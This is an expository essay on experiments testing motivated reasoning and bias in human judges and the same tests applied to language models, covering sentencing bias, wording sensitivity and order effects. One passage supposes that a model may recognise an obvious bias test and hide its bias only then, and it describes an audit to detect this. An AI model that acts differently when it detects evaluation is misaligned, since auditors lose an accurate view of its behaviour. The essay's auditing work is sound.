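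Spamann and colleagues conclude that the effect of precedent is at most not much greater than that of the defendant's character. But their own interval includes considerably larger effects. Measured in odds, the effect of the strongest precedent could be anywhere from a third to 2.6 times that of the defendant's character. The effect may also differ between countries, since the Chinese judges, analysed separately, did respond to precedent.

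The judges also chose a prison sentence, after reading instructions that used 10, 25 or 40 years as an example. Judges who saw a higher number tended to give longer sentences. The correlation was weak (0.16), but it was the clearest result in the experiment, and chance alone would produce one that strong less than 1% of the time. This influence, known as anchoring, is extra-legal but not motivated, because the example number doesn't make either side more sympathetic. A matched pair can show that an irrelevant fact changed the result, but showing motivated reasoning also requires evidence that the fact worked by making one side more attractive.

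The computer recorded which passage each judge had on screen. Judges in every country tended to start with the facts and briefs, then read the trial judgment, and spend longer on the precedent towards the end, glancing at the statute along the way. They took 35 minutes on average. Such a log can rule out the simplest explanation for ignoring the precedent, that the judge never opened it, but it can't measure how much weight the judge gave it. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the gap between the strongest defence precedent and the prosecution's was 11 points instead of six, still within the range of chance.

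Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a more ordinary dispute, over a car accident. They varied which side the law favoured, which side was more sympathetic, and whether the governing law was a firm rule or a flexible standard. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which stopped them from searching the results for a comparison that happened to show an effect. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered and, at best, weak evidence that the law did.

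The outcome depended on which state's law applied. The rule selected the law of the place of the accident, while the standard selected that of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. In a summary posted by Lutzi (2023) as *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann add that the rule may have constrained judges more than the standard, although decisions under the rule were still less predictable than they had expected. Judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to reach the result the old rule would have given. The judges also leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs, whether or not the plaintiffs were sympathetic.

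This experiment makes a sympathy gap of 45 points very unlikely for that case. It cannot exclude a gap of 16 points, because with about 30 judges in each group the margin of error can be as large as 25 points. The forged-visa and car-accident results are therefore compatible, even though only one experiment found an effect.

### Judges who disagree about politics

All these experiments used litigants whom nearly everyone would like or dislike. The experiments could not show whether judges bend the law towards their own political side, because a conservative and a liberal may both feel for a father with a dying child. Kahan and colleagues tested for this political bias by checking whether judges with different values disagreed.

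They were interested in identity-protective cognition, a form of motivated reasoning in which people assess evidence in ways that protect their standing in a group that matters to them. It helps explain why Americans with opposed outlooks interpret the same facts about climate change or gun control differently. Several studies have found that the people most inclined to reason carefully are the most divided on such issues, apparently because they are better at finding arguments for their own side. Legal training might therefore make judges more prone to this bias if it only sharpened their analysis.

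Kahan and colleagues recruited 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. They measured each person's cultural outlook and gave everyone two problems of statutory interpretation, one about littering and the other about disclosing information. They designed both problems so that ordinary people with different outlooks would tend to reach different answers, although a person's outlook had no bearing on what the statutes meant.

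The public divided along cultural lines on both problems, and law students did too, only modestly less. Judges and lawyers did not. Judges with opposing outlooks mostly agreed about what the statutes required.

The same judges did divide over the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana, much as the public did. This rules out the possibility that they kept politics out of the two legal problems simply because their political views were weaker. Kahan and colleagues credit what Llewellyn called situation sense, which they say works only on legal questions and so did not stop the judges dividing over climate change.

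Kahan and colleagues recount an older experiment that points in a similar direction. Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci showed judges and law students research on whether the death penalty deters crime. Politics affected the students' rulings on whether a court could admit the research as evidence, but not the judges' rulings. The judges' politics did affect whether they thought the research should settle the constitutional question, but that question legitimately involves values.

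Two problems are a narrow base for a claim about judging in general. Kahan's experiment could also have missed a modest effect, such as one the size of the seven-point gap that Cohen found between all-Republican and all-Democratic panels. If the 253 judges are split into two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference between them is up to 12 points, and it is wider if they are also split by version of the problem.

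A littering charge also gives a judge little reason to want a particular result. When the D.C. Circuit reviews an environmental rule, its decision can bind a whole industry, and a judge who cares about the policy has a real reason to want one result. Kahan and colleagues show that political values don't automatically influence legal reasoning, but not that judges can resist that influence when the policy is important to them and their vote will decide it.

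It is also unclear whether training protects people from sympathy as well as from politics. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools on the same kind of appeal and found the reverse of Kahan's result. The judges' decisions followed sympathy rather than the law, and the students' did the opposite. Students may treat such a case as an exam in finding and applying the authority, while judges are used to asking what should happen to the person in front of them. Whatever the reason, experiments on students are a poor guide to judicial behavior, and can overstate or understate how much irrelevant facts sway judges.

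### Invented litigants and close questions

In all of these experiments the litigants were fictional, and nobody went to prison or lost money. The low stakes could distort the results in either direction. A judge with a real defendant in the courtroom may feel more sympathy than one reading a paragraph, but may also take more care, hear better arguments and worry about reversal. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a review chapter, argues that only fairly realistic experiments with real judges plausibly apply to real courts. By that standard the 55-minute appeal and the car accident deserve more weight than the short hypotheticals, but they had the fewest American judges, and their results on sympathy conflict.

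The legal questions were unusually open. Federal appeals courts, for example, were deeply divided over strip searches when Wistrich and colleagues asked judges about them, and the Supreme Court settled the point later. Wistrich and colleagues accept that they found a "tame" realism, in which feelings influence judges where the law is unclear. None of their cases tested whether a judge would accept an appeal filed on day 31, one day late, from a tenant with a sick child. The cases also gave judges fewer choices than they would have in court, where a judge could convict the cancer patient and suspend the sentence without stretching the statute.

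Vuković and Horvat were extreme litigants. They had different nationalities, careers after the war and attitudes to the victims, and the prosecution's brief against Vuković ended with a plea to make an example of him. We cannot tell from the experiment which of these differences influenced the judges, which matters because a prejudice against Serbs would call for a different remedy from a dislike of unrepentant men.

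A trait can also be irrelevant to the question the experimenter set but relevant to the one the judge answers. The parties in the war crimes appeal had agreed that the help was not aimed at the crimes, but some judges went beyond the agreed question. One voted to free Horvat because the evidence did not show that his help had a substantial effect. Another, who complained of the lack of time, upheld his conviction largely out of deference to the trial court. A judge who reopened the facts might take Vuković's wish for more dead enemies as evidence of what he meant his ammunition to do. That judge would have misunderstood the scope of the appeal, but would not necessarily have let sympathy change how they applied the law.

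Given these limits, the experiments support the moderate claim that an irrelevant fact about a litigant can change how some judges read a statute when the statute is open to more than one reading. The forged-visa experiment is the best evidence because it is large and the fact it changes is legally irrelevant. The size of the effect varies from task to task, and researchers have detected none in some tasks. Judges have also resisted a political influence that divided the public. The review chapter calls the measured effect of law "puzzlingly weak" and warns against assuming that law explains whatever bias does not. In the father's version of the visa case, judges who had the same statute and the same defendant still split 44 to 56, and the experiment does not show why.

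## The same experiments on language models

Researchers can give a language model the same case files they gave to judges, and repeat the test as often as they like. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School did this with two experiments first run on US federal judges. One was the war crimes appeal, in which the first group of judges had favoured the likeable defendant. The other was the car accident case, in which sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges.

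### Following precedent and ignoring the defendant

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the trial court's decision agreed with precedent. GPT-4o's rulings depended strongly on precedent but not on how sympathetic the defendant was. Law students had decided the same appeal in much the same way, while the rulings of 31 federal judges had depended strongly on sympathy for the defendant and not on precedent.

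Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. In one attempt they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another they told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, concludes that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. The failed prompts don't establish this, because they show only that their wording did not change the rulings. The formalism could also come from GPT-4o's training, or from a case file that reads like an exam question.

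The role a model plays may matter too. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models act as jurors with varied backgrounds in controversial criminal cases. The models' decisions followed ideology and affinity with the defendant, and their early impressions were hard to shift. A model playing a juror with strong opinions may just be acting the part, so this is weak evidence about a model told to apply the law.

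The contrast with human judges is also less certain than it looks, because the sympathy gap shrank sharply in the seven-country follow-up and the original sample was too small to rule out a sizeable effect of precedent. Having GPT-4o decide the appeal more times would still test only one model on one case.

### What counts as an error

Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used the car accident, in which a driver giving a friend a lift crashes and injures the friend. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the experiment varied whether the law was a firm rule or a flexible standard, how sympathetic the parties were, and where the accident happened. The model had to act as a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota and decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied.

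OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so 52 percent of the time. Some other models made errors. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

With two possible answers, random guessing would be right half the time. The 61 judges scored 52 percent overall, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so their score is consistent with guessing.

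Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, as the original experiment had done, but they accept that a judge who departs from it isn't necessarily acting lawlessly. If two friends who live in Nebraska crash just across the border in Kansas, the rule requires Kansas law, and a judge who applies Nebraska law has made a mistake. The standard probably favors Nebraska law because both friends live there, but the judge has to weigh each state's connections to the dispute. A judge who gives more weight to the place of the crash may be using discretion that the law allows.

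Discretion cannot excuse all the judges' errors. If it could, they would have made almost none under the rule. They followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote Posner and Saran's argument that the apparent weakness of human judges "is actually a strength" because they can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. This reasonably justifies some departures, such as refusing to apply a rule to a situation its drafters never foresaw. It works less well for the war crimes appeal. A judge who thinks it unjust to convict people who did not direct their help at a crime has the same reason to free the unrepentant Vuković as the remorseful Horvat, so a judge who frees only Horvat is applying the rule selectively.

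### Learning the official story

Posner argued in an April 2026 lecture that the models are formalistic because they learn the "official story" of law, as the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports. Judges publish opinions that give formal reasoning but leave out the motives and institutional pressures that also shaped their decisions. A model trained on those opinions learns to reason as judges publicly claim to reason, and so follows the law more strictly than they do.

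The argument applies the legal realists' view of judicial opinions to training data. If Frank was right that a witness's twang can determine how a judge decides a case without appearing in the record, no model could learn from the record to react the same way.

But an opinion also contains the facts of the case and the result. Suppose judges in some region give longer sentences to defendants from the countryside and never mention where they live as a reason. Each judgment still records where the defendant lives and how long the sentence is, so a model trained to predict text can learn that the two go together. The official story can therefore explain a model's lack of a prejudice only if courts keep that prejudice out of their documents entirely, including the pattern of results.

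Posner also doubts that the reasons a model gives are the motives for its decisions. If they are not, the formal language in GPT-4o's rulings is poor evidence that it is a formalist. Its rulings stayed the same when the defendant changed, which is better evidence.

### Recognising the experiment

Even that evidence has limits. A model may ignore sympathy in these two cases because it has no such bias, or because the manipulation is easy to spot. Vuković and Horvat differ so starkly that any reader who knows judges should ignore character will notice which facts to ignore. The original experiments were also public before OpenAI released either model, so the models might recognise the case, or at least the kind of test.

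Another limitation of the car accident case is that if a model gives the correct answer every time, the law may be too clear for sympathy to change its decision. A harder version might have the friends live in different states and crash in a third, so that the standard gives no obvious answer.

An auditor can check whether a model recognizes a bias test by making the same trait more or less conspicuous. In one pair of files, the landlord's lawyer could describe the tenant as a recent immigrant. In another, only the tenant's name and the translated rent receipts would suggest it. If the model treats immigrants and locals alike in the first pair but not in the second, it has learned to avoid showing bias when the test is obvious, but it is still biased.

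### Measuring random variation first

Before looking for bias, an auditor has to know how often a model changes its answer for no reason at all. Suppose a model that reads one file repeatedly finds for the tenant 80 percent of the time, whoever the tenant is. If the auditor runs each version of a matched pair once, the two answers will differ in

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of pairs,

although the model has no bias. The differences will go in both directions about equally, so out of 100 pairs, roughly 16 will favour the likeable tenant and 16 the unlikeable one. Someone who saw only the first 16 could write an alarming report.

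Running the same file many times measures this variation, but a model may also be sensitive to wording. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts and asked whether the policy covered the loss. They phrased each question in nine ways, keeping the facts and the contract the same. Some versions reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, and others asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement.

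Each model answered each scenario nine times. The model reached the same conclusion under every wording in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

Some of the models gave answers that barely depended on the question. A model that always answered "yes", and always picked option A when offered a choice, would find the loss covered under five of the nine wordings and not under the other four. The instruction-following version of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios.

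The headline figure understates the consistency of GPT-4, the strongest model in the group, because a single awkward wording can prevent a unanimous result. GPT-4 gave the same answer under all nine wordings on only five scenarios, but under at least eight of the nine on 68. All 15 models are now old, and none was a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem before answering.

Researchers disagree about how far the problem has faded. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that language models are not yet fit for judges' chambers, and calls the experimental results in their favour "brittle and frequently arbitrary". *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that models from different families gave similar answers under varied settings and prompts, and disagreed with one another much less than people did. It also reanalysed another researcher's data on GPT-4.1, Claude Opus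 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that the models' answers were 20 to 24 percentage points from the average human answer, about as far as a typical person's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models with people on 25 questions about whether someone had behaved reasonably, and found that the models generally tracked the human answers.

These studies used different models and tasks, so both sides could be right about the models they tested. Because stability in one model doesn't guarantee stability in another, an auditor has to measure stability in the system that the agency or court uses.

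Matched pairs are harder to interpret when a model is sensitive to wording, because adding a sentence about a sick daughter changes the text as well as the facts. A model that changes its ruling when the question says "no or yes" instead of "yes or no" might also change it when any sentence is added. The auditor therefore needs a control, such as a sentence of similar length about the street where the defendant lives. If the sentence about the daughter changes far more rulings than the control does, and mostly in the defendant's favour, its content is the likely cause.

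### Facts that do change the result

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests in *LLMs on Trial*. They took 1,100 real judgments from Chinese criminal cases and changed one fact at a time. The facts covered 65 characteristics, including the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. These characteristics had 161 possible values in total, which produced 177,100 case files. They left out cases where the law makes the changed fact relevant, such as bribery trials when the fact was the defendant's occupation. They then had 16 language models choose a sentence.

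They measured three kinds of unfairness. Inconsistency is how often the sentence changes, in any direction, when the fact changes. Bias is a steady shift in one direction, for example towards longer sentences for men. Unequal inaccuracy means that a model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another.

Bias and unequal inaccuracy don't always occur together. Suppose the real sentence was 150 months for both a man and a woman, and a model gives the man 100 months and the woman 200. The model is biased against women, but it is equally inaccurate for both, since it is off by 50 months each time. If it gave the man 150 months and the woman 200, it would be both biased and less accurate for the woman.

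In the main analysis, Hu and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how much chance affects their output, to zero. The sentence still changed in more than 15 percent of comparisons on average. These comparisons were between files that differed in one fact, not identical files run twice, so the figure combines the effect of the changed fact with random variation.

For bias, they compared each judgment only with altered copies of itself, so that the seriousness of the crime could not distort the result. They ran 96 such comparisons per model. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone should produce about five significant results out of 96. The probability of getting k or more is

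P = Σ C(96, l) × 0.05ˡ × 0.95⁹⁶⁻ˡ, summed from l = k to 96,

where C(96, l) is the number of ways to choose l comparisons from 96. Ten or more would occur about 2 percent of the time. Fourteen of the 15 models in this analysis had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain.

The formula treats the comparisons as independent, but many came from the same judgments, so the true probabilities may be somewhat higher. The number of significant results is also a poor measure of how large each effect is. Most comparisons used about 1,100 judgments, so a difference of a few weeks in sentence length could be significant if it were consistent enough.

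When a defendant's sex or household registration affected the models' decisions, they usually treated women more leniently and tended to give longer sentences to defendants registered in the countryside. Earlier research had found the same patterns in human courts. Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately also tended to be more biased, as one would expect if they had learned from real results as well as from official reasons. But some models also responded to sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments seldom mention, so they must have picked up part of their bias elsewhere.

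The level of the court was among the facts that most often changed the sentence, but this extra-legal effect, like anchoring, is not motivated reasoning. Higher courts usually hear more serious crimes, so a model may have inferred that the crime was worse than the file suggested.

The less consistent models showed fewer statistically significant biases, and so did models run at a higher temperature. Randomness makes a steady effect harder to detect but does not remove it. An agency that raised the temperature and then found fewer significant biases would have made its system less predictable and possibly no fairer.

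Most of the 16 models were small or mid-sized and did not reason before answering, and all have newer successors. Within the group, newer and larger models were not less biased, and a DeepSeek reasoning model was not significantly fairer than the rest. None of the models sentenced well. They missed the real sentence by 65 months on average, and their average error was 219 percent of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100 percent, so some of the models' sentences must have been far too long.

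The models' age and size may explain part of the contrast with GPT-5's perfect score, but the tasks also differ. The car accident case had two possible answers, and the law clearly favoured one. A prison sentence can vary by as little as a month, within a range where the law leaves the choice open. A bias too small to change a yes-or-no ruling can therefore still lengthen a sentence.

### Victims, prestige and the order of evidence

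Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models on traits known to influence people. Liu changed names, settings and numbers in the published cases so the models could not simply recall them, and ran each version ten times. One test asked the models to rate the moral character of a student whose classmate had borrowed her iPad and either returned it safely or broken it. The others compared a prestigious company with an ordinary one in a discrimination suit, a doctor with a receptionist in an embezzlement case, and an expert witness from Yale with one from Ohio State in a capital case.

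| | Higher character rating for the victim (9-point scale) | Prestigious company's damages | Doctor's extra sentence (years) | Higher death-sentence rating with the Ohio State expert (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 0.9 | 2.0 times | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 1.4 | 1.6 times | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.5 | 2.1 times | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 times | No valid answer | No valid answer |
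| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 3.1 times | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| People in earlier studies | 0.5 | 3.0 times | 0.7 | 1.5 |

Prestige mostly influenced the models less than it influenced people, and the models treated victims at least as generously. But ten runs are too few, as the company result shows. Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. The largest must have been against the prestigious company, because the ordinary company's ten awards totaled only about $243 million. Without that one award, Gemini's average for the prestigious company would fall from $74.5 million to about $47 million, and its ratio to the ordinary company's average would fall from 3.1 to 1.9.

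Some of these traits may also be legally relevant. Employees of a prestigious firm may lose higher salaries when it discriminates against them, and a doctor who steals from patients abuses more trust than a receptionist who does the same. Rating a victim's character is not a legal ruling. The expert's university is the least confounded of the four manipulations, and the models showed much less bias than people on it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek have since replaced the models that Liu tested.

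The order in which a file presents the evidence is a more clearly irrelevant factor. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. Each model rated guilt from 1 to 10 in 720 independent trials. Both gave higher ratings when the incriminating passage came last, as Polish judges, lawyers and lay people had done in an earlier experiment.

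The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o, which suggests that newer models may be improving. The average ratings hardly changed when Bessis and colleagues repeated the trials at a lower temperature, so the effect was not random noise. Unlike people, GPT-4o also gave a higher final rating if it had to give a provisional one halfway through the file, whichever passage came last. An office that asks a model for a preliminary view before the defence evidence arrives could unintentionally raise the model's estimate of guilt.

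An order effect can look like motivated reasoning in an audit. If an agency's files always put the claimant's evidence first and the agency's reply second, a model that gives extra weight to the last passage will seem to favour the agency. This isn't motivated reasoning, because the extra weight depends on the passage's position and not on which side it supports. Swapping the order would show whether the model favours the agency or the last passage.

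### Closer to the average judge

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the individual judges' sentences were. The study suggests on this basis that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

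The lower variation is an advantage for defendants, whose sentences should not depend on who hears the case. But it comes from comparing 123 different judges with repeated answers from one model. A fairer comparison would use the variation in one judge's sentences when that judge sees the same case again.

The claim about accuracy is weaker. Nobody knows the correct sentence, so the study uses the judges' average as a minimum standard. Any decision-maker that stays near the middle will do well by that standard. Suppose five judges give 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8, and they miss it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always gives 10 years misses it by only 2, so it counts as more accurate than the judges, even though its sentences are always longer than their average.

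The average also includes any bias that most of the judges share. If they all added a year for defendants from poor districts, a model that added the same year would match them perfectly. Detecting this bias requires matched pairs, so two cases with fixed defendants aren't enough.

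## How a wanted result bends rules, precedents and facts

A matched pair can show that a likeable party wins more often, but not where in the judge's reasoning the preference took effect. A judge makes many smaller decisions before reaching a ruling, such as what a vague word means, what happened, which precedent is closest and whether the court should hear the claim, and a preference can affect any of them.

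### The late landlord

Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, ran experiments on serving Chinese judges to find where bias enters their decisions. In one case, the judges had to set a tenant's compensation after the landlord delayed the move-in date. Katz reports in *Reducing Sympathy Bias* that they awarded the tenant more when the file described the landlord as a person of poor moral character, although the landlord's character does not affect the tenant's loss from the delay.

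Liu and Li also found that judges justified such results by interpreting legal standards and concepts to suit them and by being flexible about whether a law applied at all. The judges inferred causation and foreseeability in one version of a case but denied them in the other, and they drew different conclusions from the same facts.

Suppose the tenant is a translator who lost a commission after she could not move in on time. The lease promises "reasonable" compensation, which a judge could read as covering lost work or only hotel bills. A statute protecting residential tenants may or may not apply to a flat also used as an office. She may have lost the commission because of the delay or because she works slowly, and the landlord may or may not have been able to foresee the loss. If the landlord once wrote that the builders might need longer, a judge could treat the message as a fair warning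 or as an excuse.

A small bias at each step can add up. Suppose the translator is paid only if she wins on applicability, causation and foreseeability, and the three rulings are independent. If she has a 50 percent chance on each when the landlord is decent, she wins all three 12.5 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If dislike of the landlord raises each chance to 60 percent, she wins all three 21.6 percent of the time. Raising her chance on each issue by a fifth therefore raises her chance of being paid by nearly three-quarters.

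Liu and Li call the judges' interpretations strategic, though the judges may not have noticed what they were doing. Their list of techniques is most useful for deciding where an auditor should look. Each technique is also an ordinary part of legal reasoning, so finding one in an opinion is not evidence of bias without a matched pair for comparison.

### Vague words and ways of reading them

The result people want can influence how they classify a fact as much as how they interpret a rule. Katz describes an experiment by Sood and Darley in which participants had to decide whether public nudity had caused "harm", which the law required for a criminal penalty. Participants saw more harm when the nudist was promoting a political view they opposed.

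In one of Katz's own cases, a statute gives passengers $400 if the "commencement of flight" is at least eight hours late, regardless of who was at fault or how much harm the delay caused. A plane leaves the gate 7 hours and 55 minutes late and takes off 8 hours and 2 minutes late. The passenger wins if a flight commences at take-off and loses if it commences at the gate. Some participants read that a negligent crew had seriously inconvenienced a passenger who didn't complain. Others read that bad weather had hardly troubled a passenger who complained habitually.

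Katz gave 262 American lay people this case and three others, and told each person to use one of three methods of interpretation. Among those told to choose the most reasonable policy, support for the sympathetic party was 26 percentage points higher than for the unsympathetic one. The gap was 22 points among those told to follow the legislature's likely intention, and it disappeared among those told to follow the plain meaning of the text. In a second experiment, on 339 legal practitioners, sympathy affected decisions in two of the four cases, and again had less influence under the plain-meaning instruction.

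Part of this difference may be legitimate. In another case, the question was whether someone had littered by leaving containers of drinking water outdoors, either for hikers or for drug smugglers. A participant told to choose the most reasonable policy could fairly think that helping smugglers is bad policy. Katz also assigned the methods at random, whereas judges often choose their own. A judge who chooses after seeing who the parties are can pick the method that helps the preferred side.

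### Precedents and threshold questions

No two cases are identical, so a judge who relies on a precedent must decide which differences matter. In 2007, the political scientists Eileen Braman and Thomas Nelson tested whether the policy views of undergraduates and law students affected how similar they found two discrimination cases. Some of them did see similarity in line with their views. Engel's survey of experiments, *Judicial Decision-Making* (2022), cites the result as a demonstration of motivated reasoning.

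Furgeson, Babcock and Shane (2008) asked law students whether a tax law was constitutional. They kept the legal materials the same and changed only whether the law raised or lowered taxes. Liberal students were more willing to strike down the tax cut, and conservative students were more willing to strike down the tax increase. The effect appeared even among students who believed their policy views had not influenced them, as Kunda's account of the illusion of objectivity would predict.

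A preference can also influence a threshold issue, which a court settles before it considers who is right. One is standing, or whether the person suing has enough at stake to bring the case. A judge who expects to dislike the answer on the merits can avoid giving it by finding that the plaintiff has no standing. Braman tested this on law students in 2006, and Engel reports that some, but not all, of their political opinions correlated with their decisions.

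None of these three experiments used judges. Kahan and colleagues found that law students divided along political lines over statutes on which judges mostly agreed, so the three experiments may overstate how much politics affects a judge's view of a precedent. Liu and Li's experiments are better evidence about judges, but they concern sympathy and dislike, which may be harder for judges to set aside than politics.

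### Arguments that change weight

In 1999, Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon published a way to measure how a decision changes the apparent strength of the arguments. Simon later applied the theory behind it to legal decisions, including in a 2004 article. The theory holds that people make a hard case manageable by adjusting the weight of conflicting considerations, without noticing, until most of them support one answer. Engel describes the process as running from the evidence to a provisional conclusion and back to the evidence.

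To test this, experimenters ask people to rate a set of arguments one by one before telling them there is a case to decide. After some unrelated tasks, the same people decide the case and rate the arguments again. Any movement in the ratings towards their decision is called a coherence shift.

Engel and Rahal (2020), in *What the Judge Argues is Not What the Judge Thinks*, used the method on students in Bonn. In their case, a driver doing 55 km/h in a 30 km/h zone brakes to save a cat, loses control and hits an above-ground oil tank. The damage comes to €45,000, and paying it all would bankrupt the driver. They assigned some students to act as the judge and others as the tank owner's attorney. Everyone rated eight arguments from 1 to 7, before and after deciding how much the driver should pay. The table shows the average change in each rating.

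| Argument | Attorneys (51) | Judges who awarded everything (14) | Judges who awarded less (46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *For the owner* | | | |
| Owner did nothing to cause the crash | +0.8 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Driver was speeding | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Payment would make the owner whole | +0.7 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Payment would deter others | +0.6 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| *For the driver* | | | |
| Tank stood above ground | −0.7 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
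| Driver meant to save a cat | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Payment would bankrupt the driver | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Payment would make others too cautious | 0.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

A single score can summarise each column. Let sᵢ be +1 if argument i supports the result and −1 if it opposes it. The average shift towards the result over n arguments is then

C = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ × (afterᵢ − beforeᵢ).

C is 0.49 for the attorneys and 0.44 for the judges who awarded everything. It is only 0.04 for the judges who awarded less, if we count the driver's arguments as the supporting ones. Many of these judges chose a compromise, so they had less reason to discount either side.

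The cat argument lost weight in all three groups, including the one whose decision it supported, so the drop can't be a shift towards the result. Perhaps saving a cat seemed more important before the students knew about the oil tank. This kind of experiment therefore needs a control group that reads the whole case and rates the arguments again without deciding anything.

A coherence shift can occur without motivated reasoning. Someone who starts without a preference will show one if they lean slightly one way and then find the arguments on that side stronger. To connect the shift to a motive, an experimenter has to create the motive, as Engel and Rahal did by assigning some students the role of attorney, and check whether the ratings move in its direction.

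Engel and Rahal also tracked the students' eye movements while they considered the arguments. Attorneys spent more time on the arguments for their client, but how long a student looked at an argument was essentially unrelated to how much its rating changed. The second set of ratings predicted whether a student would choose full damages with 77 percent accuracy, and eye movements predicted it with 75 percent accuracy. Engel and Rahal concluded that finding a decision and justifying it are separate mental activities, and that judges' written reasons are acts of persuasion rather than accounts of how they decided.

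The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because both predictions also used the student's role. Attorneys mostly asked for the full amount and judges mostly awarded less, so guessing from the role alone would have been right for 84 of the 111 students, or 76 percent. When Engel and Rahal left the role out, accuracy fell to 69 percent for the ratings and to about 60 percent for eye movements, while guessing "less than full" every time would have been right for 53 percent. Since eye movements predict the decision so poorly, their failure to match the ratings is not surprising. These data do not establish that the two activities are separate, though they may well be.

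### The same doctrine for the other side

A symmetry test checks whether a Supreme Court justice applies a doctrine as readily when it helps the other side. Lee Epstein, Christopher Parker and Jeffrey Segal applied this test to free speech in *Do Justices Defend the Speech They Hate?* (2013). They found that liberal justices supported free-speech claims more often overall, but that both liberals and conservatives tended to favour speakers from their own side.

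The test works better with two groups of judges than with one. Suppose liberal justices support 75 percent of claims by liberal speakers and 60 percent of claims by conservative speakers. The liberal speakers may have had stronger cases. But if conservative justices hear the same cases and support 45 percent of the liberal speakers' claims and 65 percent of the conservative speakers' claims, case strength cannot explain both patterns, because it would push both groups in the same direction. The combined asymmetry is (75 − 60) − (45 − 65) = 35 points.

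Legal views could still account for some of this. If conservative speakers often challenge limits on campaign spending, a justice who sincerely believes that spending money is not speech will vote against many of those speakers. Comparing cases on the same kind of speech, such as protests outside clinics and army bases, would reduce the problem.

Canons of interpretation suit a symmetry test because Llewellyn's list has a canon for each side. Katz summarises a study by James Brudney and Corey Ditslear (2005) of 632 Supreme Court decisions on workplace law from 1969 to 2003. Both liberal and conservative justices used canons about language to support results that matched their own ideology. Frank Cross found the same pattern for the plain-meaning rule in 120 decisions from 1994 to 2002.

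This pattern could arise without any manipulation of the canons. A justice who votes liberally in 75 percent of cases, and mentions canons in a random selection of them, will use canons for liberal results 75 percent of the time. A stricter test would have neutral readers decide which result the canon supports in each case, then check how often each justice follows it when it supports the result that justice usually opposes. Katz also accepts that the two studies are not conclusive.

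### When the better advocate wins

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much the quality of the two sides' arguments affects a machine adjudicator's decision. They used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments. Another 20 set-ups, made from various models with different amounts of reasoning, acted as judges. In each trial, a judge model read one argument for each party, each by a different advocate.

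Because Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to the parties at random, each advocate should win about half its contests if the quality of the arguments makes no difference. If two advocates meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ of those contests, the judge model's persuadability is

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

An advocate that wins 75 contests out of 100 gives a persuadability of (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. Possible values range from 0 to 0.5.

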